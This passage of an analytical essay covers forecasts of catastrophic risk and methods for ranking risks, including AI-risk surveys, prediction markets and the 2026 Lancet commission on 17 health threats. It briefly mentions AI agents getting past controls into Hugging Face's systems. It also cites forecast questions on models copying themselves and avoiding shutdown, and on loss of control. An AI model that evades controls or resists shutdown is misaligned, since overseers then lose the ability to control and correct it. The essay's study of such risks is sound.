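The same respondents had overestimated how many beginners with access to models would finish the central tasks in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Superforecasters came closest, expecting 16 per cent, and virologists were furthest off, at 40 per cent. The actual figure was 5 per cent. The groups were small and the differences between them noisy, but the forecasts were clearly too high overall. Forecasters had underestimated how well models would do on written tests and overestimated how much they would help in a laboratory. A forecaster who corrects only the first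 mistake will overestimate the danger.

Learning the result moved opinions slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median dropped to 0.2 per cent. The researchers also asked how the results of a repeat trial with newer models would change the estimates. If a quarter of the beginners with models succeeded, against 5 per cent of those without, the median would rise to 0.7 per cent. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3 per cent. A funder can use these answers to judge in advance how much another trial could change expert opinion, although the o3 result is a reason to expect smaller changes in practice.

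### A standing panel of experts

A single tournament shows opinion at one moment. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy roughly every month. The organisers can therefore see whether the experts' views change when new evidence arrives.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June 2026, reports a survey from April and May of that year. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it arrived in that period, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey's definition of AGI required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

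The 2050 date is easy to misquote because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, and so would reach even odds only after 2050. Dates also vary with the definition used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two outcomes sound similar.

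The institute has warned, in another 2026 report on the panel, that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This fits the results on the Olympiad and the virology test. The experts' AGI date may not be wrong by a similar amount, since a model can score well on tests and still fail at much of an occupation. But three underestimates of test performance in a row are enough reason to plan for milestones to arrive earlier than the median date.

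### Conditional questions and the indicators they supply

Researchers can also ask which near-term events would change a long-range estimate. In a follow-up to the tournament, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and saying how each answer would change their mind.

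A forecaster's conditional estimates have to average out to the current one:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe, given the event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe, given no event)

If a forecaster puts a risk at 25 per cent, thinks a particular event is as likely as not, and would raise the estimate to 30 per cent if it happened, they must lower it to 20 per cent if it did not. This helps with monitoring because practitioners can also learn from an event not happening. Someone who would become more worried after an alarming test result, but no less worried after a reassuring one, is not treating the test as evidence.

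The question that would most change the worried group's estimate was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent. But they gave it only a 1 per cent chance, so on average they expected to change their estimate by less than 0.02 percentage points. Another of the worried group's questions was whether major powers would go to war, perhaps because a war would speed up investment in AI.

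Events like these are good indicators because people chose them for their relevance to the risk, not because data was available. They are still hard to judge when they happen. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past several controls and into Hugging Face's systems. This is relevant to the METR question but does not settle it, because the question requires an independent finding on all three abilities.

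The best question could be expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap between the sceptics and the worried group. Karger had hoped that short-term disagreements would explain the long-term ones, but the project found little evidence that they did. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, with the sceptics putting the chance at 90 per cent and the worried group at 88. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30 per cent, against 40 per cent for the worried group. They differed mainly over when the danger would come. If the sceptics are right, society has much longer to prepare, but neither group's forecasts would justify ignoring the problem.

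### Weekly forecasts, platforms and AI forecasters

Annual surveys are too slow for a crisis that develops in weeks. Sentinel, a small forecasting team, searches the news for signs of events that could kill a million people or more, and publishes a weekly roundup with probabilities on specific questions. Many of the questions cover earlier steps towards a catastrophe, such as whether a conflict will spread to another country within a few months. These steps happen often enough for readers to check the forecasts within a year. A good record would show that the team judges early steps well, but it would be much weaker evidence that the team can judge the last step, from a serious crisis to a global catastrophe, because that step almost never happens.

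Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, updates its estimates continuously. In the summer of 2022 its users put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30 per cent, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 9 per cent on a similar question. A year later the Metaculus estimate had risen to 38 per cent, and its estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI had risen from 6 to 15 per cent. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the site attracts people who already worry about such risks. The rise is more informative than the level because a bias in who takes part affects both years' estimates, although newcomers can change the mix of forecasters.

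Prediction markets, where people bet money on outcomes, do badly on rare and distant events because traders can often earn more elsewhere than by correcting a wrong price. Suppose a ten-year contract pays $1 if no catastrophe happens and sells for 70 cents, which implies a 30 per cent risk. A trader who is certain of safety would earn 3.6 per cent a year by buying it. If a savings account pays 4 per cent, nobody has a reason to correct the price, unless the market also pays interest on the money staked. Someone who expects extinction has no reason to bet on it either, because they could not collect the winnings.

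AI systems are the newest kind of forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which puts the same questions about future events to language models and people. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of about 0.08, and the best model had about 0.10 (lower is better). A linear extrapolation of the models' past scores had them matching superforecasters around the end of 2026.

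AI forecasters as accurate as people would be valuable mainly because they are cheap to run. A monitoring team could ask a thousand questions every morning and have a person review the few answers that had changed. Researchers could also word one question a hundred different ways and see how much the answers vary, which would exhaust human participants. Scoring would remain a problem, because a model's estimate of extinction risk is as hard to check as a person's. Models also learn from human writing, including human forecasters' published estimates, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

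### Using the numbers in policy

Policymakers have often ignored forecasts, partly for good reasons. Karger cites research on American intelligence agencies, which ran accurate crowd forecasting systems but did not use the results in their reports. Analysts had little to gain, since people remember bad forecasts and forget good ones. Decision-makers also wanted to know the mechanism behind a judgement, which they could not get from an anonymous crowd's number. Sarma and colleagues add that an official cannot tell from a 20 per cent chance of some event whether a given policy would change it. They recommend using AGI forecasts as scenarios to plan for, and asking forecasters how the outcome would differ under different policies, as the study of epidemics did.

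Karger defends numerical estimates by arguing that people who debate these policies already rely on unstated forecasts. When an official calls a risk "low", one listener may take that to mean one in a million and another 10 per cent. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause extinction at about 15 per cent. Published estimates give people a common starting point and let them say where they disagree. Economists have surveyed forecasters about inflation in this way since the 1960s, although inflation forecasts can be checked within a year.

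Karger advises testing a decision against both groups' estimates. Suppose a government is considering a $100 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4 per cent is right, the programme would save an expected 3.2 million lives, at about $31,000 each. If the experts' estimate of 3 per cent is right, it would save an expected 24 million, at about $4,000 each. Many governments spend far more than either amount to save a life, so the dispute would not affect the decision. The government would also have to forecast how much the programme would reduce the risk, which is probably harder than forecasting the risk itself.

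If the same calculation uses the public's revised estimate of 1 in 30 million, the programme would save only about 27 lives, at nearly $4 billion each. Nobody knows how far superforecasters and experts would lower their estimates after seeing the same list of rare events. Testing this would cost little, and the result could matter more to a government than the gap between the two groups' estimates.

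## Frameworks for ranking risks

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, if only roughly, but governments and foundations with limited budgets also have to decide which risk to fund next. Most ranking methods combine a risk's likelihood with the harm it would do, and some also consider how far money could reduce the risk.

| Method | Inputs | Rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | A likelihood band and an impact band for one scenario per risk | Place each risk in a cell of a grid | A chart of risks |
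| Expected loss | A probability and a death toll or cost | Multiply them | One number per risk |
| Amenable DALYs | Forecasts of health loss in a good future and a bad one | Subtract one from the other | Years of healthy life that policy could save |
| Importance, tractability and neglectedness | The size of the problem, its response to extra effort, and current spending | Multiply three ratios | Good done per extra dollar |
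| Benefit-cost analysis | A measure's effects, a price for each effect, a discount rate and the measure's cost | Compare benefits with cost | Whether the measure is worth paying for |
| Classification by critical systems | The systems each scenario would break and how the damage would spread | Group scenarios that share these features | Weak points common to several risks |

These methods can put the same risks in different orders. Three invented risks show how:

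| Risk | Chance per decade | Deaths if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 per cent | 1 million |
| B | 0.1 per cent | 1 billion |
| C | 2 per cent | 20 million |

### Matrices and national registers

The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified government assessment, places about 90 risks on a five-by-five grid. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they find plausible after excluding highly unlikely ones. They estimate the chance of that scenario occurring within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or two years for attacks, and score its effects, including deaths, economic cost and disruption to services.

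| Score | Likelihood | Deaths in the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2 per cent | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1 per cent | 9 to 40 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 per cent | 41 to 200 |
| 4 | 5 to 25 per cent | 201 to 1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25 per cent | Over 1,000 |

Each step up either scale is a roughly fivefold increase, so adding a risk's two scores gives a crude measure of its expected deaths. This measure fails in the top band for deaths, which has no upper limit. The pandemic scenario in the 2023 edition involved up to 840,000 deaths, yet it scores 5 for deaths, the same as an event that kills 1,001 people. If the bands continued in fivefold steps, the pandemic would score 9.

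On a matrix whose top impact band is "1 million deaths or more", the three invented risks also fall into the same band. Only likelihood then separates them, so they rank A, C, B. An official following this order would prepare for A first, although B's expected death toll is ten times A's.

A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order below the top band. On the British scales, an event with a 4.9 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for deaths. An event with a 5.1 per cent chance of killing 201 people scores 4 for both, so it ranks higher, although its expected death toll is about a fifth as large. Among catastrophic risks, the rarer ones are usually also the more severe, and Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix can then produce decisions worse than random choice.

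Defenders of matrices can reply that the register is for emergency planners, who mainly need to know what kinds of event to prepare for, and that giving precise numbers would overstate what anyone knows. This is a good defence for floods and power cuts, but it is much weaker for global catastrophes, which all fall into the top impact band. The government could easily fix much of the problem by adding more bands.

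The choice of scenario is harder to fix. The United Kingdom's 2017 risk register had separate scenarios for an influenza pandemic and a new infectious disease, and it estimated that the new disease would cause up to 100 deaths. COVID-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the country. A single scenario leaves out milder and worse versions of the same risk, and the likelihood score applies only to the version officials chose.

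The register's grid did not include AI in 2023 because the government classed AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that it assesses separately from sudden emergencies. Readers therefore could not use the grid to compare an AI disaster with a pandemic.

### Expected loss and very small probabilities

Multiplying each risk's probability by its death toll gives an expected 1 million deaths per decade for B, 400,000 for C and 100,000 for A. B, which was last on the matrix, now ranks first.

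This order is only as reliable as the probability assigned to B. If B's true chance is below 0.04 per cent per decade, C ranks above it. Forecasters often differ by far more than that about rare events, as superforecasters and experts did in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Anyone who ranks risks this way should therefore report how far each estimate can move before the order changes.

The more fundamental objection is that tiny probabilities of vast harm come to dominate the calculation. Suppose risk D has a one-in-a-billion chance per decade of causing human extinction. Among the 8 billion or so people now alive, its expected toll is about eight deaths, which is negligible. But *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) estimates that Earth alone could support at least 10 million billion future human lives. Counting those lives as lost raises D's expected toll to 10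 million, so D outranks B. Anyone could then justify spending the whole budget on a very unlikely disaster by assuming it would do enough harm.

One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Any such threshold is arbitrary, and it makes the ranking depend on how analysts divide up the risks. If the threshold is 0.01 per cent, B counts at 0.1 per cent, but an analyst who splits it into 100 variants of 0.001 per cent each would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every solution to the problem has implausible consequences.

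When there is no record of similar events, nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance. The chance that the argument behind the estimate contains a mistake is far larger than either, so an analyst can give such estimates little weight without adopting a general rule against small probabilities. Asteroid estimates deserve more trust because they rest on a physical record.

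The objection that such rankings depend on tiny probabilities and unborn generations matters less for the risks that now get most attention. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.4 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among domain experts. People wear seat belts and buy fire insurance against smaller chances. The estimates may be wrong, but they are not tiny, and the expected losses are very large even if a government counts only people alive today.

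### How the Lancet Commission chose 17 threats

On 11 October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a comparison of obesity, nuclear war, smoking and AI in a single unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Natalia Kanem, former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, chaired the 35-member commission.

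IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022), which announced the commission, named pandemics, climate change, conflict, demographic change, high body mass index and antimicrobial resistance as threats to examine. It did not name AI, but it left the list open to other prominent threats that emerged, which allowed the commissioners to add AI later. Nearly four years after the announcement, AI is one of only two threats that the commissioners described as having "extinction potential".

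NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act* reports that the Lancet commission began with hundreds of candidate threats and used evidence from 204 countries and territories. To qualify, a threat needed both a large burden and measures that could reduce it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future*. The commission defined a large burden as more than 1 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) between 2025 and 2100. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, quotes the commission's comparison of 1 billion DALYs with two COVID-19 pandemics.

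The commissioners measured how much policy could change the burden of each threat. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* defines "amenable" DALYs as the difference between a threat's DALYs in the plausible worst and best scenarios over the period. For example, if smoking caused 12 billion DALYs in the worst scenario and 5 billion in the best, its amenable burden would be 7 billion (these figures are invented).

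Accounts of the entry rule differ slightly. Dockrill applies the 1 billion threshold to avoidable DALYs, while Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, quotes Kanem as applying it to the burden forecast in the reference scenario, the commission's central projection. The difference could matter for a disease that causes great harm but that policy can hardly reduce, which would qualify only under Kanem's version.

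The commissioners arranged their findings as a pyramid. Of the 17 threats that met their criteria, malicious AI and nuclear conflict are at the top because they could cause extinction, and the other 15 are below as "major catastrophic threats". The bottom tier covers the wider range of risks and causes that shape health. The press has reported figures for at least eight of the 17 threats. *Ожирение, ядерная война и ИИ* (2026), from Mixnews, a Russian-language news site in Latvia, gives several of them.

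| Threat | Amenable DALYs, 2025 to 2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity, including poor diet and low physical activity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict, including the famine after it | 9.35 billion |
| Poor mental health | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |
| Collapse of international aid for health | Up to 1.5 billion |

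The other nine are air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, conventional war, high alcohol use, high blood pressure, naturally occurring pandemics, smoking and unhealthy ageing.

Adding these figures together would count some losses more than once, because the commission calculated each burden separately and one person's heart disease can count under obesity, high blood pressure, smoking and poor education. Mixnews gives 246 billion DALYs as the combined loss from the 17 threats, but Dockrill describes that number as the forecast burden of all disease and injury over the period. Dockrill's description fits the existing data much better, since the world now loses a little under 3 billion DALYs a year, or more than 200 billion over 76 years even without population growth.

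### Obesity beside AI and nuclear war

Obesity's 23.1 billion amenable DALYs, the difference between the worst and best plausible futures, work out at about 300 million a year. COVID-19 caused about 500 million in total, so the difference is equivalent to another COVID-19 pandemic about every 20 months. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that the obesity estimate rests on more empirical data, while the AI estimate is theoretical because no malicious AI event of global magnitude has occurred.

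The AI estimate depends heavily on whose probability the analyst uses. Anderson reports that the commission drew on the 2022 tournament's estimates, and CNN reports that the commissioners noted "wide divergence" among forecasters. If extinction around the middle of the century took an average of 50 healthy years from each of 10 billion people, the loss would be 500 billion DALYs. At the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent, the expected loss from extinction is 2 billion DALYs, about the same as climate change in the table. At the experts' 3 per cent, it is 15 billion, which would put AI third.

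Anderson also cites a personal estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, of more than 10 per cent within the next decade. That would mean at least 50 billion DALYs, more than twice the figure for obesity. This rough calculation leaves out AI disasters short of extinction, and the commission's own model is surely more detailed. But it shows that AI could rank first or near the bottom of the list, depending on which forecast a reader accepts.

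The nuclear figure probably comes mostly from wars that some people survive. In the same tournament, the estimates of extinction from nuclear war were 0.07 and 0.55 per cent, which on this arithmetic gives 0.35 to 2.75 billion DALYs, far below the commission's 9.35 billion. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the commission's count of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, or about one close call every three years. If each close call had a 1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, and the rate stayed the same, the chance of at least one such war by 2100 would be about 22 per cent. Nobody knows the true chance of escalation, and the commission's description of the likelihood as "low" fits a wide range of numbers.

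The figures in the table may not all measure the same thing. The AI and nuclear figures must be weighted by a small probability, because the worst case for either would cause hundreds of billions of DALYs. Asianet Newsable describes the climate figure as the gain from limiting warming to about 1.8°C instead of letting it reach 4.4°C, apparently without adjusting for how unlikely the hotter future is. RAND's reviewers put the chance of warming above 4°C at under 1 per cent. Weighting the climate scenarios by likelihood too would shrink the climate figure considerably.

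DALYs also leave out people who are never born, so the DALY burden of extinction in 2050 would include only the years that people alive at the time would have lived. Dockrill notes that better education reduces the forecast burden partly by slowing population growth. Some of the 16.1 billion DALYs for education therefore come from people who would never exist, and many readers would not count that as a health gain.

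The commission partly dealt with this problem by putting AI and nuclear war in a separate tier, regardless of their DALYs. This is sensible, because adding up DALYs alone would make obesity seem more important than either. But the commission did not say how many DALYs of ordinary harm would justify ignoring a 1 per cent chance of extinction, so a health minister must still use judgement to divide money between the two tiers. CNN reports that the accompanying editorial in *The Lancet* says the goal was not to rank threats.

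Kanem, quoted by Anderson, called the definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive", and the list is therefore much wider than researchers' definition of a global catastrophic risk. Obesity, for example, can cause enormous suffering without preventing any society from feeding itself or recovering, and governments have decades to change course, whereas after a nuclear war they may have no chance to correct their mistakes.

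The commission's heading for AI, "malicious AI", is narrower than the risks it covers. Common Dreams lists AI-designed bioweapons, autonomous nuclear weapons and ransomware against health and financial institutions, which all fit the heading. But it also quotes a passage on "loss of control" over AI systems that pursue their own goals, which can happen without a malicious user. A government that read only the heading might concentrate on criminals and hostile states and overlook accidents at AI companies.

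### What the commission left out

The commission accepted that asteroid strikes and supervolcanic eruptions could in theory cause extinction, but excluded them because they are so unlikely this century. The exclusion is right for asteroids. RAND's figure of one impact by a 3-kilometre object about every 10 million years gives a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 over 75 years. Even if such an impact killed everyone, the expected loss would be about 4 million DALYs, less than 0.5% of the entry threshold.

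The likely death toll is a better reason to exclude supervolcanoes than their low probability. One supereruption in about 15,000 years means a chance of about 0.5 per cent over 75 years, slightly higher than the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI, but a supereruption would probably kill far fewer people. If it killed a tenth of humanity, the expected loss would be about 250 million DALYs, a quarter of the 1 billion threshold. It would have to kill 40 per cent of humanity to reach the threshold. Governments can also do little to prevent an eruption, though they could prepare for the famine.

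According to Dockrill, the commission left out mirror life because nobody has created it yet and it is too early to quantify the danger. The same could almost be said of the worst AI scenarios. The difference seems to be that forecasters in the 2022 tournament had already produced numbers for AI that the commission could multiply. This kind of ranking can't include a threat that nobody has asked forecasters about, however dangerous it is.

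The commission wants a "Monitor of 21st Century Global Threats to Health" to keep the estimates up to date. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME* had expected the report in February at the Munich Security Conference, but it came out about eight months later. The probabilities for AI predate ChatGPT. A monitor that replaced the estimates every year, and listed threats it could not yet quantify beside those it could, would be more useful than a second commission.

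### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Amenable DALYs show how much health policy could save at most, but not what it would cost to save it. Funders who want the most good from an extra dollar often use three criteria: how big a problem is, how much of it extra effort would solve, and how little others already spend on it. Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, chooses its causes this way. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, showed how to turn the criteria into a formula, which 80,000 Hours helped make popular:

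good done per extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources / extra dollar)

The three ratios stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness. When they are multiplied, the middle quantities cancel, which leaves good done per dollar.

Suppose that the world spends $10 billion on each of the invented risks and a funder can add $1 billion, an increase of 10 per cent. For C, solving the whole problem would prevent 400,000 expected deaths per decade. If 10 per cent more money solves 1 per cent of it, the extra money prevents 400,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4,000 deaths. The same calculation for all three risks, with B much less tractable than the others, gives:

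| Risk | Expected deaths per decade | Share that $1 billion would remove | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 1 per cent | 1,000 | $1 million |
| B | 1,000,000 | 0.01 per cent | 100 | $10 million |
| C | 400,000 | 1 per cent | 4,000 | $250,000 |

The order is now C, A, B. The largest risk comes last because money hardly affects it. The methods so far have therefore given three different orders for the same three risks:

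| Method | Order |
|---|---|
| Matrix with a top band of 1 million deaths | A, C, B |
| Expected deaths | B, C, A |
| Deaths prevented by the next $1 billion | C, A, B |

Marginal value is the right basis for deciding where to spend the next dollar, but it depends on how much risk that dollar would remove, which is the number people know least about. The case against B depends entirely on the claim that $1 billion would remove only 0.01 per cent of the risk. If the true share were 0.4 per cent, B would tie with C. Analysts can check a claim about bed nets with a randomised trial, but for a programme against engineered pandemics they have expert opinion and, at best, conditional forecasts like those in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI-enabled epidemics.

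Neglectedness attracts the most criticism. A problem may get little money because others looked at it and found nothing useful to do, or because it is imaginary. Some projects also need a minimum amount of money to work. If a vaccine factory costs $1 billion, the first $500 million achieves nothing by itself, and a funder would do more good by completing someone else's half-built factory than by starting a new one.

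Part of this criticism does not apply to the formula, because neglectedness is only a multiplier. If extra effort would solve nothing, the product is zero however little others spend. Neglectedness is included because returns usually diminish, as the first researchers on a problem take the most promising projects. If the world spent only $2 billion on A, the same extra $1 billion would increase spending by 50 per cent. By the formula, that would prevent 5,000 deaths and move A ahead of C. Where returns do not diminish, as with the factory, analysts should estimate the effect of the money directly and leave neglectedness out.

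The criticism is strongest when people use the criteria informally, scoring each from 1 to 10 and adding the scores. A tiny, intractable problem can then rank high just because nobody works on it. Adding scores is valid only if each step on the scale represents the same multiple, such as a tenfold increase. The scores are then logarithms, and adding them is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

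### Benefit-cost analysis

Treasuries usually ask whether a particular measure is worth its cost. An analyst lists the measure's effects compared with doing nothing, puts a price on each, reduces the value of later effects, and compares the total with the cost. Unlike the calculation above, this method can include effects other than deaths, such as lost output, and it shows whether even the best available option is worth funding.

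American agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million, based on how much extra pay people accept for riskier jobs. By that standard, spending $1 billion on any of the three hypothetical risks would be worthwhile, even B, which costs $10 million per death prevented. But governments usually count only benefits to their own citizens. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if the deaths are spread evenly, only about one in 25 of the lives saved would be American. The cost per American life saved would then be $6.25 million for C, $25 million for A and $250 million for B, so only C would still be worthwhile.

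Governments may neglect global risks even when reducing them is worthwhile. Each country pays the full cost of its programme but gets only a small part of the benefit, so every country may decline a measure that would be excellent value if they shared the cost. For a funder who cares about people everywhere, government neglect is therefore weaker evidence that the work is not worth doing.

Even so, national benefits may justify much more spending than governments now approve. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary benefit-cost analysis, which counts only the people alive today in one country, already supports large programmes against catastrophic risk. A measure that cut the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save an expected 34,000 of about 340 million Americans. Valuing each life at $13 million, that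 is worth about $440 billion. The result depends on showing that a measure has that effect, which is also the weak point of the marginal-value calculation.

The discount rate matters most for distant dangers. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit 75 years away counts for about a ninth as much as the same benefit today. At 7 per cent, it counts for less than a hundredth as much. Economists justify discounting money on the grounds that money invested now grows and that future people will probably be richer. The second argument fails for a catastrophe that leaves the survivors poorer. Some analysts therefore discount costs and economic losses but not lives, or use a low rate for long horizons.

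Prices also become unreliable when the losses are extreme. The $13 million figure comes from what people accept for small changes in their own risk while society carries on. Nobody has observed what people would pay to avoid losing half of humanity. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that when the probability of ever-worse climate outcomes falls too slowly, the expected loss has no upper limit and the result depends on where the analyst cuts off the calculation. An analysis of a catastrophe should therefore show totals for several cut-offs and discount rates instead of a single total.

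### Which systems a catastrophe would break

All the methods so far start with a list of separate hazards. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) starts with what a catastrophe would do to the systems that keep people alive. For each scenario, an analyst records which critical systems it would damage, from the body's cells and organs to ecosystems and the institutions that distribute food and power. The analyst also records how the damage would spread around the world, for example through the atmosphere, trade networks or a replicating pathogen, and why people might fail to prevent or contain it.

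Classifying hazards by how they cause harm does not rank them, but it can change priorities. Different departments would normally handle a large asteroid impact, a supereruption and a nuclear war, but all three could put enough material into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight and ruin harvests. A government that can feed its people without normal harvests is better prepared for all of them. A programme to build that capacity might not be the best response to any one hazard, so governments that assess hazards one at a time might never choose it.

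Suppose that the invented risks B and C both kill mainly through famine, and that $1 billion spent on emergency food production would cut deaths from B by 0.2 per cent and from C by 0.6 per cent. The programme would prevent 2,000 expected deaths from B and 2,400 from C. The total of 4,400 is higher than the 4,000 that the best measure against C alone would prevent, even though the programme prevents fewer deaths from C. An analyst who picks the top risk and then looks for the best measure against it would miss this programme, but one who ranks measures by their total effect across all risks would find it.

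Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, agree with other critics that researchers study hazards too much in isolation from one another and from the vulnerability of societies. They also object that a small, unrepresentative group makes the value judgements that a ranking needs, such as how much future generations should count. A list of single hazards also leaves out the main danger that RAND's reviewers saw in AI, its effect on the likelihood of other catastrophes.

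Interactions between risks can matter a great deal even when the overall estimate for each risk stays the same. Suppose that risk A is a regional war, risk C is a pandemic, and a war triples the chance of a pandemic in the same decade. If C's overall chance is still 2 per cent, the chance is 5 per cent in decades with a war and about 1.7 per cent in decades without one. Preventing the war would then avoid its own 100,000 expected deaths and about 67,000 more from pandemics. A list that treats each hazard separately therefore undervalues preventing A by two-fifths. If an analyst added the 67,000 to A's total but left C's at 400,000, the sum of the two totals would count those deaths twice. The commission's 17 burdens cannot be added because they overlap in the same way.

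Defenders of ranking risks separately argue that nobody can estimate every interaction between them. Seventeen threats form 136 pairs and 680 groups of three. Each would need its own probabilities, which forecasters find hard to give even for one threat. The UN survey lists too many links to help a planner choose among them. A ranking of separate risks is at least clear enough for critics to find its mistakes.

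A workable compromise is to rank the risks separately, then estimate only the few links that could change the order. In the example above, the link makes preventing A two-thirds more valuable, but the next $1 billion still does more against C. That would change only if a war made a pandemic far more than three times as likely. Reporting that threshold gives forecasters a specific question to answer, which is much easier than estimating all 136 pairs.

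## Why new risks are noticed late

Ranking methods can handle only risks that someone has already proposed, and new risks often reach the list late or get no response once they are on it. This can happen because nobody thought of the risk, because somebody did but the people in charge did not believe it, or because they believed it but prepared nothing. Each of these failures needs a different remedy. For example, better scanning for new risks does not help a government that has read the warning but left its stockpile empty.

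When a risk is noticed late, someone has usually already described it, but in a field that has little contact with the people the risk would affect. Wintle and colleagues report that in 2012 very few conservation practitioners had heard of synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms for chosen purposes, although its products might one day spread through the habitats they protect. Scientists from the two fields met in 2013 to discuss it.

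Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, suggest that old stories also narrow what people look for. In the flood myth, a single sudden event comes from outside and one man knows about it in advance. People often ask researchers which catastrophe they should worry about most, as though survival depended on guessing correctly. Slow damage from society's own systems makes a duller story and attracts less attention. Beard and Hobson favour methods that explore many possible futures, and they describe a different story, in which people survive because they have built resilience to many disasters. Resilience is the only remedy for this failure that would work against a hazard nobody had imagined.

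### The false-alarm problem

Even when someone spots a new risk, officials often have good reason to doubt it. Suppose a scan collects 1,000 weak signals, of which 5 point to real dangers. If it flags 80 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the rest, it raises 4 real alarms and about 100 false ones. An official who dismisses every alarm will be right about 96 per cent of the time but will miss all 4 real dangers.

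More checking makes the alarms more believable. The table assumes that each further check is as accurate as the scan and makes its mistakes independently.

| Stage | Real dangers left | False alarms left | Chance that a remaining alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 5 | 995 | 0.5 per cent |
| After the scan | 4 | 100 | 4 per cent |
| After a second check | 3.2 | 10 | 24 per cent |
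| After a third check | 2.6 | 1 | 72 per cent |

Checking alarms until most of those left are real also discards almost half of the real dangers. If each check takes a year, the warning reaches a minister two years after the scan. Assuming that the checks are independent is also optimistic. If the people who do them trained together, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check will add less than the table shows.

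The harm from false alarms depends on how officials respond to them. If a proper study of one signal costs $200,000, studying all 104 alarms costs about $21 million, or $5 million for each real danger. That is very cheap for a danger that could kill millions. It is much harder to justify banning a line of research or vaccinating a country on a 4 per cent chance that the danger is real. Officials who treat investigating and acting as the same decision will therefore reject many warnings that were worth studying.

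The real proportions are unknown. The hit rate of the 2009 conservation scan was far above 4 per cent, but it counted moderate effects on conservation as hits, a much less demanding standard than catastrophe. A scan of the same quality will produce more false alarms when the outcome is rarer.

### Acting before the evidence is in

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that when a technology is young, people could easily change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know the harms, companies and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, public-health doctors in the United States objected to leaded petrol in 1925, when few cars used it. Most rich countries began to phase it out only from the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country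 to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on thin evidence or risk acting too late. Collingridge was mainly concerned with people's dependence on a technology. In AI the greater difficulty is the speed of development, since a developer can release a new model before outsiders have finished studying the last one.

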